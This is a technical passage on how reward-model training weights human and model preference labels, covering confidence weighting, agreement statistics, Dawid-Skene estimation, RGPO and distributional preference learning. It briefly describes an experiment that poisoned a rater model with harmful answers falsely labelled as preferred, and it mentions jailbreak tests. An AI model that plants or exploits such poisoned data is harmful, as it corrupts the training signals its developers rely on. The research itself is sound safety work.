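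Afzali and colleagues prefer weighting to filtering because the best cut-off varies between datasets. Across six combinations of model and data, weighting averaged 72.3% and the 30% filter averaged 68.5%. However, the weighted results come from the same group of experiments as one of the higher human baselines, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the lead. In a check that did not depend on the reward model, GPT-4 compared answers from two larger models trained with DPO against the starting model's answers. It preferred the trained models' answers 56.3% and 83.1% of the time after weighted training, and 53.1% and 77.8% of the time after training on human labels.

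With the Qwen models, weighting labels by 2p − 1 averaged 72.7%, compared with 69.4% for weighting by p. A label with p = 0.5 gets half the weight of a certain label when the weight is p, and no weight when it is 2p − 1.

Afzali and colleagues call their confidence score, C, "well-calibrated", but do not compare it with how often the labels are right. Their small raters agreed with the human labels on 63–69% of pairs, and a calibrated rater that is right 64% of the time would have an average C of 0.28. In one of their examples, the human rater chose the other answer even though C was 0.9999, which implies one error in 20,000. The prompt was about avoiding taxes, and both answers were fragments about where to download something, so there was hardly any basis for a confident choice. In another example, both answers read "You're welcome." and C was appropriately low, at 0.03.

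The small model's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors on unfamiliar answers. In another experiment, the larger model kept writing new answers during training and the small model rated them. On HH-RLHF, weighted training reached 55.1%, unweighted training 56.3%, and a dedicated reward model 85.3%. If the small model had been less confident about the answers it misjudged, weighting should have reduced the effect of those errors.

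Post-training can damage calibration in large models as well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that post-training made the match much worse. Developers who want soft labels from a chat model therefore need to check its probabilities against human choices. One common correction divides the gap between the two options' scores by a constant before converting it into a probability. This makes an overconfident rater less confident without changing which option it prefers, but a constant chosen for one kind of prompt may not suit others.

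### What confidence weighting costs

Weighting by certainty removes most of the influence of pairs that are nearly equal. With a weight of 2p − 1, a label that is 55% likely to be right counts a tenth as much as a certain one, and a filter at 30% deletes it. The reward model trains on fewer differences that don't matter, but the remaining labels exaggerate distances, as they do when developers discard ties. In the earlier example, filtering raised the majority's share from 70% to 76%, which increases the estimated reward difference from 0.85 to 1.13 although nobody's preference has changed.

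Keeping only the pairs that raters are most confident about leaves mostly easy ones. Raters are quickly sure that a complete answer beats a broken one, but a strong model rarely writes broken answers, so it has little to learn from the comparison. The pairs that make an expert hesitate, such as two proofs where one has a subtle gap, may contain the mistakes the model still makes. Keeping the most confident 30% within each subject would preserve the mix of subjects but still favour the easiest proofs.

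Weighting by certainty gives confident raters more influence whether or not they are right. Suppose two equally accurate people each label 1,000 pairs, and only the labels they feel confident about are kept. If one is confident about 950 pairs and the other about 600, and they disagree because their tastes differ, the trained model will lean towards the taste of the more confident person. Measuring confidence relative to each rater's own average would restore the balance, but it would unfairly penalise someone whose pairs really were easier.

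Model raters can be wrong with high confidence about a whole class of answers. Afzali and colleagues added harmful answers, falsely marked as preferred, to the data that trained their small rater. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, accuracy on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. Weighting reduced the drop but could not prevent it, because the rater had learned to score harmful answers higher and its confidence was computed from those scores.

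Developers can also use low confidence to decide where to collect more labels. If a rater is 55% sure, three more people's judgements would show whether the answers are close, whether that rater lacked the knowledge to tell them apart, or whether people firmly disagree. A developer who deletes the pair treats all three cases as noise.

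## Weighting by inter-rater agreement

When several people judge the same pair, developers can weight a label by how well the raters agree instead of by how sure each one feels. They first need a measure of agreement, and the common measures differ in how they treat ratings that are close but not identical.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is hard to compare across rating forms, because raters who choose at random agree half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

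κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random while using each label as often as they actually do. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 answers. If one accepts 60 answers and the other 70, Aₑ is 54% and kappa is 0.13. If the second rater accepts only 30, Aₑ falls to 46% and kappa rises to 0.26, although the raters now differ far more in strictness.

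Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed disagreement to the average disagreement expected by chance. With the usual quadratic weights, the disagreement between two labels is their squared difference.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) calculates alpha in several ways for the same ratings, in which four people score 12 items from 1 to 5. The fourth row of the table shows the result of the paper's interval formula with every 5 changed to an 8.

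| Distance between two labels | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Nominal: all different labels are equally far apart | 0.743 |
| Ordinal: distance depends on how many ratings lie between them | 0.815 |
| Interval: squared difference | 0.849 |
| Interval, with 5 recoded as 8 | 0.933 |
| Ratio: squared difference divided by squared sum | 0.797 |

Recoding 5 as 8 changes neither the raters' judgements nor the order of the categories, but it raises interval alpha. Nobody in this example confused a 5 with another score, so the recoding increases only the disagreement expected by chance. Ordinal alpha is 0.815 under either coding. Quadratic kappa assumes the same even spacing as interval alpha. The choice of distance can decide whether data pass a quality check. Social scientists often rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions below that. These ratings pass with the ordinal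 and interval distances but fail with the other two.

Quadratic weights have another drawback for graded preferences coded from −3 to 3. Two raters who choose −1 and 1 disagree about which answer is better, while two who choose 1 and 3 disagree only about how much better it is, yet both disagreements get a weight of 4. If the analyst counts steps between the six options instead of using the codes, the disagreement about which answer is better gets a weight of 1 and the other still gets 4.

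### Contested items and unreliable raters

Agreement weights can be set per item or per rater. An item's weight depends on how evenly its votes split, so a 2–2 split reduces the influence of all four votes, including those of careful raters. A rater's weight depends on how often they match the consensus, and it applies to all their votes, including those on easy pairs.

Careless raters and close calls can be mistaken for each other because both lower agreement. A pair can seem contested if two of its four raters were careless, and a rater can seem unreliable if most of their pairs were close calls.

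Votes from a few raters are also a noisy measure of how much people disagree about an item. If opinion on a pair of answers is evenly divided, four raters will be unanimous 12.5% of the time and split 3–1 half the time. If 90% of people prefer one answer, four raters will be unanimous 66% of the time and split 3–1 30% of the time. A 3–1 vote is therefore common for both kinds of pair.

Scoring raters by how often they agree with the consensus inflates their scores, because each rater's own vote helps form the consensus. If three raters each choose between two options by flipping a coin, each one agrees with the majority 75% of the time. Comparing each rater only with the other raters removes this inflation.

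Developers can account for contested items without an agreement weight by training on every vote separately. For a 3–1 vote, the Bradley-Terry losses average to the loss for a soft label of 0.75. When the two responses have equal scores, this averaged loss pushes the scores apart half as strongly as a unanimous vote would, and a 2–2 split does not push them apart. Reducing the votes to one majority label discards how divided the raters were, and an agreement weight restores part of that information.

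### Estimating reliability without correct answers

We need correct answers to score raters, but when their votes conflict, we can't find those answers without knowing which raters to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where observers make errors and the true response may be unknown. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' error rates.

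Suppose three raters each vote on the same 100 pairs. In the simplified version below, each rater has a single accuracy, A and B are equally likely to win, and raters make errors independently.

| Votes | Number of pairs | Majority right, first estimate | Majority right, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| Only rater 3 dissents | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| Only rater 2 dissents | 21 | 87% | 90% |
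| Only rater 1 dissents | 13 | 68% | 38% |

The first step treats the majority's choice on each pair as correct. Rater 1 matches that choice on 87 of the 100 pairs, and raters 2 and 3 each match it on 79, so their starting accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.

The second step recalculates the probability that each majority is right. Rater 1's accuracy of 87% means odds of 6.7 to 1 of being correct, and the other two raters' accuracy of 79% means odds of 3.8 to 1 for each. When rater 1 disagrees with the other two, the odds in favour of the majority are 3.8 × 3.8 / 6.7, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a probability of 68%.

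The third step rescores the raters using these probabilities instead of treating the majority as certainly correct. On each of the 13 pairs where rater 1 dissents, that rater gets 0.32 of a correct answer and the others get 0.68 each. The accuracies become 85%, 74% and 74%.

The calculation then repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing. After a few dozen rounds, the accuracies settle at 90%, 70% and 70%. Rater 1's vote now outweighs the other two combined, so the method reverses the majority on 13 pairs. If its assumptions hold, the expected share of correct labels rises from 87% to 90%.

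This procedure uses expectation-maximisation, or EM, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the result can depend on the starting point. If every estimated answer were reversed, accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would explain these votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote tends to lead to the solution in which raters are usually right.

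The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true answer. The matrix can represent habits that a single accuracy score cannot. One rater may recognise winners well but call a tie whenever the lead is small, while another never calls a tie.

Independence between raters is the least realistic assumption for preferences. If raters 2 and 3 both like long answers and rater 1 doesn't, their shared taste looks like evidence that they are accurate. The method also ignores how hard each item is. In 2009 Jacob Whitehill and colleagues proposed a model in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the rater's skill and the item's difficulty, but estimating both requires enough overlap in the items that raters label.

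Comparisons permit another approach, because the same answer can appear in several pairs. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined Bradley-Terry with an estimate of each rater's quality. In their model, known as Crowd-BT,

P(rater j prefers A) = ηⱼ σ(d) + (1 − ηⱼ) σ(−d)

Here d is the difference between the scores of A and B, and ηⱼ is the probability that rater j reports the preference that the scores produce rather than its opposite. ηⱼ is 1 for a faithful rater, 0.5 for one who guesses at random and 0 for one who always reverses the preference. If 75% of faithful raters would prefer A, a rater with ηⱼ = 0.9 chooses A 70% of the time. The inattention model of Liu, Wang and colleagues gives the same figure for a rater who reads 80% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, but it cannot represent a rater who reverses preferences.

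Crowd-BT can evaluate a vote on a pair that nobody else judged if other comparisons determine the scores of both items. Typical preference datasets don't meet this condition because each answer appears in only one comparison. A reward model could supply the scores, but its errors would affect the estimates of rater quality.

### Agreement filters in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

NVIDIA uses agreement to filter the labels in its datasets instead of giving them graded weights. For *HelpSteer2*, three people rated every answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The team kept the three most similar ratings. Its contractor, Scale AI, removed raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others, and at least two people reviewed each rating. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining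 helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

About half of all ratings were discarded. Answers had 3.41 raters on average. If that average includes every rating collected, keeping three ratings per answer and dropping a tenth of the samples would remove only about a fifth of the ratings, so the contractor's checks probably removed most of the other discarded ratings.

| Quality rated | Kappa at first | After clearer instructions, trimming and checks | After dropping disputed samples |
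|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The second column of figures reflects both real improvements and selection. During the project, the team clarified how to treat unusual cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions, which could have made raters more consistent. But selecting the most similar labels raises kappa by itself. With only two options, at least three of any five votes must match, so the three most similar labels would agree perfectly even if all five raters flipped coins. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it acts mainly on the samples where the first three raters disagreed.

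Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. When most ratings are high, chance agreement is high too, so a few disagreements lower kappa a lot.

The comparison data followed similar rules. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues illustrate the filter with labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the filter excludes the pair. The filter is less effective when the raters in a minority agree with each other. If five raters give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2, whose average, 1.67, rounds to 2. The pair enters training as "better", although two of the five raters thought the other answer was better by the same amount. The average of all five labels is 0.2, which rounds to 0 and would have excluded the pair.

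HelpSteer3-Preference applied this procedure to 40,476 pairs and drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. After filtering, Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.894 to 0.897 for general, scientific and programming prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. Multilingual preferences were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 2.04 for general prompts. A smaller spread lowers the chance disagreement in kappa's denominator, so kappa can be lower even if raters disagree no more. A rough calculation from these figures gives an average squared disagreement of about 0.83 for multilingual pairs and 0.87 for general ones.

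The HelpSteer2 team considers inter-rater agreement crucial for training. Its Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer, scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had better instructions and answers from stronger models, and its raters scored two answers to the same prompt in sequence. A direct test would compare a reward model trained on the filtered labels with one trained on all the labels for the same answers.

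### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO, a more elaborate way of using agreement. It infers a winner for each pair, drops pairs it infers to be ties, and weights the loss on the rest. They used helpfulness judgements from MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, and from a version of HelpSteer2 that preserves disagreements, with 11,824 pairs.

RGPO first converts each judgement into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie. It then applies Dawid and Skene's method with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater. The probability that pair i has true label t is proportional to

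πₜ × ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ)

where πₜ is the overall share of pairs with label t, yᵢⱼ is rater j's vote on pair i, and Cⱼ(t, y) is the estimated chance that rater j votes y when the true label is t. The product runs over everyone who judged the pair. The most probable label becomes the training label.

A rater's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix, which are the chances of correctly recognising a win for A, a tie and a win for B. Someone who always identifies the better answer but never calls a tie therefore scores 0.67. On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

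Huang and colleagues argue that estimating labels and reliability together prevents unfair penalties for raters who received many ambiguous pairs. It does so only partly, because the method can identify some ambiguous pairs as ties but treats all pairs with a true winner as equally difficult.

To compute the loss weight, RGPO ignores tie votes and adds up the reliability of the raters on each side. If P is one side's share of the total, the entropy and the agreement score are

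H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

s = 1 − H

Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. A final step compresses the scores:

weight = ½(tanh(s / λ) + 1)

The constant λ is normally 1. The table shows the results for equally reliable raters.

| Votes | Agreement score s | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 or 4–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
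| 2–2 | 0 | 0.50 |

A unanimous pair's final weight is only 1.7 times that of a 3–2 pair. Without the last step, it would be 34 times as large. Training on each vote separately falls between the two, since a 5–0 vote initially produces a gradient five times as large as a 3–2 vote does.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training methods, DPO, SimPO and IPO. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error so that each pair has a finite target. The table gives scores without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

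| Data and method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.28% | 36.9% | 49.12% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55% → 38.30% | 43.7% → 46.6% | 50.82% → 51.95% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45% → 63.29% | 36.1% → 37.6% | 73.09% → 80.05% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04% → 42.94% | 51.9% → 53.1% | 54.56% → 55.82% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
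| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78% → 31.82% | 35.0% → 36.7% | 44.34% → 46.42% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62% → 40.32% | 6.1% → 26.1% | 31.01% → 38.46% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72% → 38.78% | 40.0% → 41.8% | 47.56% → 48.19% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores, counting raw AlpacaEval win rates. The four that fell all involved Qwen, two on Arena-Hard and two on raw win rate. Huang and colleagues report that 15 of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO.

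RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered scores. SimPO on HelpSteer2 reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and adding RGPO recovered about two thirds of the loss. When Qwen was trained on HelpSteer2 with RGPO, its length-controlled win rate still fell below its starting value under all three methods, though by less than without RGPO.

### Why weighting added little

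Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using DPO on MultiPref with Llama.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels, with inferred ties dropped | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.6% |

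RGPO's weights alone made almost no difference to the length-controlled win rate and slightly lowered the other two scores. Inferring new labels and dropping ties produced 1.93 of RGPO's 2.75-point gain on the length-controlled win rate and 1.7 of its 2.9-point gain on Arena-Hard. Weights seemed to help when Huang and colleagues added them to this cleaned data, but the extra 1.2 points on Arena-Hard correspond to only six of 500 prompts.

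With inferred labels, using the uncompressed score s as the weight lowered the length-controlled win rate from 37.48% to 35.54%, the same as for plain DPO. Four ways of rescaling s did better, with win rates between 36.36% and 38.30%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the uncompressed weights are too small for effective training. These weights may also discard too much useful information, since a pair on which raters split 3–1 gets less than a fifth of the weight of a unanimous one.

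The results for different values of λ show no clear pattern. As λ rose from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5, the length-controlled win rates were 36.07%, 38.30%, 37.65%, 36.88%, 36.40% and 39.08%. Huang and colleagues attribute the best result, at λ = 3, to "aggressive scaling", but in their formula a larger λ makes the weights more equal, and at λ = 3 a unanimous pair counts only 1.3 times as much as an evenly split one. Every run used the same random seed, so the differences may largely be due to chance.

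Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing which pairs enter training. When every vote counted equally, 12.27% of MultiPref's pairs and 11.71% of HelpSteer2's were ties. RGPO raised these shares to 29.03% and 31.90%. The increase makes sense under Dawid and Skene's method, because raters scatter their votes between A, B and a tie when two answers are equally good. Once the confusion matrices reflect this pattern, a split vote becomes evidence for a tie even if nobody chose that option.

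Dropping inferred ties reduced the number of MultiPref training pairs by 19%, from 9,177 to 7,424. Training time per pass through the data also fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues present this as an efficiency gain from focusing on better labels, but the smaller number of pairs is enough to explain it.

The experiments do not show how much the estimates of rater reliability matter. A simpler method could treat all raters equally and drop the same number of pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the closest votes. If it performed as well, the confusion matrices would be unnecessary. The experiments also do not compare RGPO with training on every vote separately, which already gives contested pairs less influence.

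HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so RGPO treats each position in that dataset's lists of ratings as if it were one rater. Each of the six positions mixes ratings from many people. Huang and colleagues found that the positions' reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 and that their scoring patterns differed, and they take this as evidence that the positions contain useful information. But HelpSteer2 added raters only after the first three disagreed. If the list follows the order in which people joined, the later positions contain only disputed answers and would look different even if all raters were equally good. The fourth and fifth positions had the largest score differences between paired answers, which fits this explanation.

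All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Other language models judged the answers on both tests. Huang and colleagues also note that very few public datasets have several judgements per pair, which limits how widely anyone can test such methods.

### Agreement with something other than the votes

A trained model can stand in for the missing votes when each pair has only one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how far the model in training agrees with a rater's label:

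m = Y tanh(Δ / 2)

Δ is the DPO reward difference between answers A and B, and Y is 1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. If the model gives the rater's choice probability p, then m = 2p − 1. Afzali and colleagues use the same formula to weight labels by a small model's confidence. At Δ = 1.10, m is 0.5 if the rater chose A and −0.5 if the rater chose B.

A negative m doesn't show whether the rater or the model is wrong. At the start of DPO, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so Δ and m are zero for every pair. Later, labels that contradict the model include mistakes by raters and corrections the model needs. A weight that decreases as m decreases would reduce the influence of both.

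*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models on the preferences of minority groups. It gives a pair less weight when a separate reward model for the whole population strongly favours the answer that the group's rater rejected. This requires only one vote per pair, but it reduces the influence of a group's distinctive preferences as well as its errors.

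Liu and colleagues propose monitoring whether raters are consistent with themselves, rather than checking them against an expert as companies often do. They point out that preferences usually have no true label and that two careful people can legitimately disagree.

Suppose one rater reads 80% of pairs carefully and shares the expert's taste on 70% of them, while another reads only 50% carefully but shares the expert's taste on 90%. If both guess on the other pairs, the first matches the expert 66% of the time and the second 70%, so scoring raters by agreement with the expert ranks the less careful one higher. If careful judgements never change and both raters see the same pairs twice, the first repeats their choice 82% of the time and the second 62.5%, so scoring by consistency ranks the more careful rater higher. But a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one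 would be perfectly consistent, so repeating pairs does not reveal every careless rater.

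## When disagreement is not error

Weighting by agreement treats a split vote as a worse measurement than a unanimous one. This is right if the dissenting raters made mistakes or guessed. But if 40% of people really want a shorter answer, a 60–40 vote is accurate, and giving it less weight discards information about what the model's users want.

### What happens to a 60–40 split

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A on one prompt and 95 of 100 prefer A on another. Training a Bradley-Terry model on every vote gives reward differences of 0.41 and 2.94. Majority labels reduce both prompts to the same label, "A", and neither reward difference then has a finite target. RGPO's uncompressed agreement score would multiply the loss by 0.03 for the first prompt and 0.71 for the second, but both targets would stay unbounded. A filter that keeps only unanimous items would delete both prompts.

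Real datasets have few votes per pair but many similar pairs. The table assumes that five people, drawn at random from the same two populations, judge each of many pairs like these.

| Training labels | Share for A learned on 60–40 pairs | Reward difference, 60–40 pairs | Reward difference, 95–5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 60% | 0.41 | 2.94 |
| Every vote, weighted by the pair's agreement | 75% | 1.09 | 4.26 |
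| Majority label | 68% | 0.77 | 6.76 |
| Majority label, weighted by agreement | 81% | 1.43 | 9.91 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 88% | 2.03 | 14.72 |

Only the unweighted votes preserve the 60–40 split. Agreement weights exaggerate it because five people drawn from this population all choose A 7.8% of the time and all choose B only 1.0% of the time. RGPO's compressed weights exaggerate it less and would give A 70% with majority labels.

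Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree multiplies the reward difference by the number of raters, so using more raters per pair increases the distortion. This filter also removes 91% of the pairs on which people would split 60–40 but only 23% of those on which they would split 95–5, which leaves few examples of the questions that divide people.

### Why raters split

Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause. Besides length, the common causes were formatting (20% of cases in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2), unclear prompts (20% and 22%) and aesthetic taste (14% and 22%). One unclear prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One model described itself as a robust database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are sensible readings of the request. In another 20% of MultiPref cases, both models refused, but in different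 ways.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than errors, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, so a careless vote on two answers of different lengths would look like a difference in taste. The three people who assigned the causes also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

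They then tested whether reward models give contested pairs smaller score differences. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings gave an average difference of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When raters favoured opposite answers, the average was 1.22, or 1.34 when both sides felt strongly. The model therefore treated the most divisive pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

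Training on every vote did not solve this. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well score differences identify contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model scored below that, with 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote. The calculation above assumes that a reward model can recognise which pairs divide people. A real one has to infer this from the text, and about 10,000 pairs may be too few to learn it.

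Model raters picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, one did so in 73.1% of agreed pairs and 73.8% of contested ones. When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused, this rater favoured the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. If a developer decides that a model should refuse whenever some raters think it should, the model would therefore lose points on a benchmark scored by such a rater.

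### Reward models that keep the spread

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts a few.

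Suppose 80% of users would gain 1 unit if the chatbot left the grants out, and 20% would gain 20 units if it mentioned them. Mentioning them is better by 3.2 units on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives it a reward difference of −1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn that measuring intensity can give control to the people with the most extreme preferences.

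If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, Bradley-Terry provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B loses to A but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. The three who prefer A could prevent this by falsely ranking B last, which would cut B's average to 40%. So even training on every vote can misrepresent a split among raters when one set of rewards has to fit more than two answers, and raters who understand the method have a reason to misreport their preferences.

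Distributional preference learning replaces an answer's single score with a range of scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the loss when a rater prefers A to B is

L = −log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

This resembles Thurstone's model, except that the spread can differ between answers. A 60–40 split could come from a small lead with little spread or a large lead with a lot of spread, and one pair isn't enough to distinguish them. The model has to learn the difference from other comparisons involving similar answers.

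Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward models this information. In the version above, differences between answers' mean scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the conflicting standards behind the labels.

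They then used the spread to make the reward model cautious, scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
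| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution over fixed score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one unless they scored answers cautiously, so the benefit depends on how the developer uses the spread. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and the conflict came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values.

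Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to graded preferences from several raters. Their version treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one, then learns to predict the distribution of raters' labels. Grades help because they distinguish two strong votes for each side from four ties, although both average to an even split.

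This version identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences as accurately as Bradley-Terry. A model that predicted the distribution of 1–5 ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. All three scores are better than chance, but the models still ranked a contested pair below an agreed one more than a third of the time. That is accurate enough to choose prompts for people to inspect. When Zhang and colleagues read the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in the WildBench benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear.

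### Whether there was a preference to measure

Preserving every vote makes sense only if the votes express preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine them. They sorted responses into four types and applied this classification to 44 cases in PRISM in which one rater's scores for identical replies to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

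| Type | Share of the 44 cases | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | 57% | A routine thank-you exchange scored 100 and 50 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
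| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the task or the answer | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 2% | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

These shares describe ratings that had already failed a consistency test, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The sorting was also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and then classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Context could also explain some of these cases, since PRISM's raters saw up to four replies side by side at the start of a conversation, and a greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better one.

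PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such differences as constructed preferences. However, raters as a group scored the first request 14.9 points higher, which suggests that some saw a real difference between sabotaging a reactor and recklessly maximising its power.

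In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful than the other, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of non-attitudes, since even someone who weighs harms in an unusual way should recognise that a more graphic request is worse. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so both percentages depend on that person's judgement.

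### What removing inconsistent raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. They report that removing these raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority judgment on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, though both figures need qualification.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap.

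Each verdict came from repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote, with scores above 50 counted as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 17 flips are 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and the published 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some prompts whose average score is near 50. Without comparing against random halves, we can't tell how many flips consistency explains.

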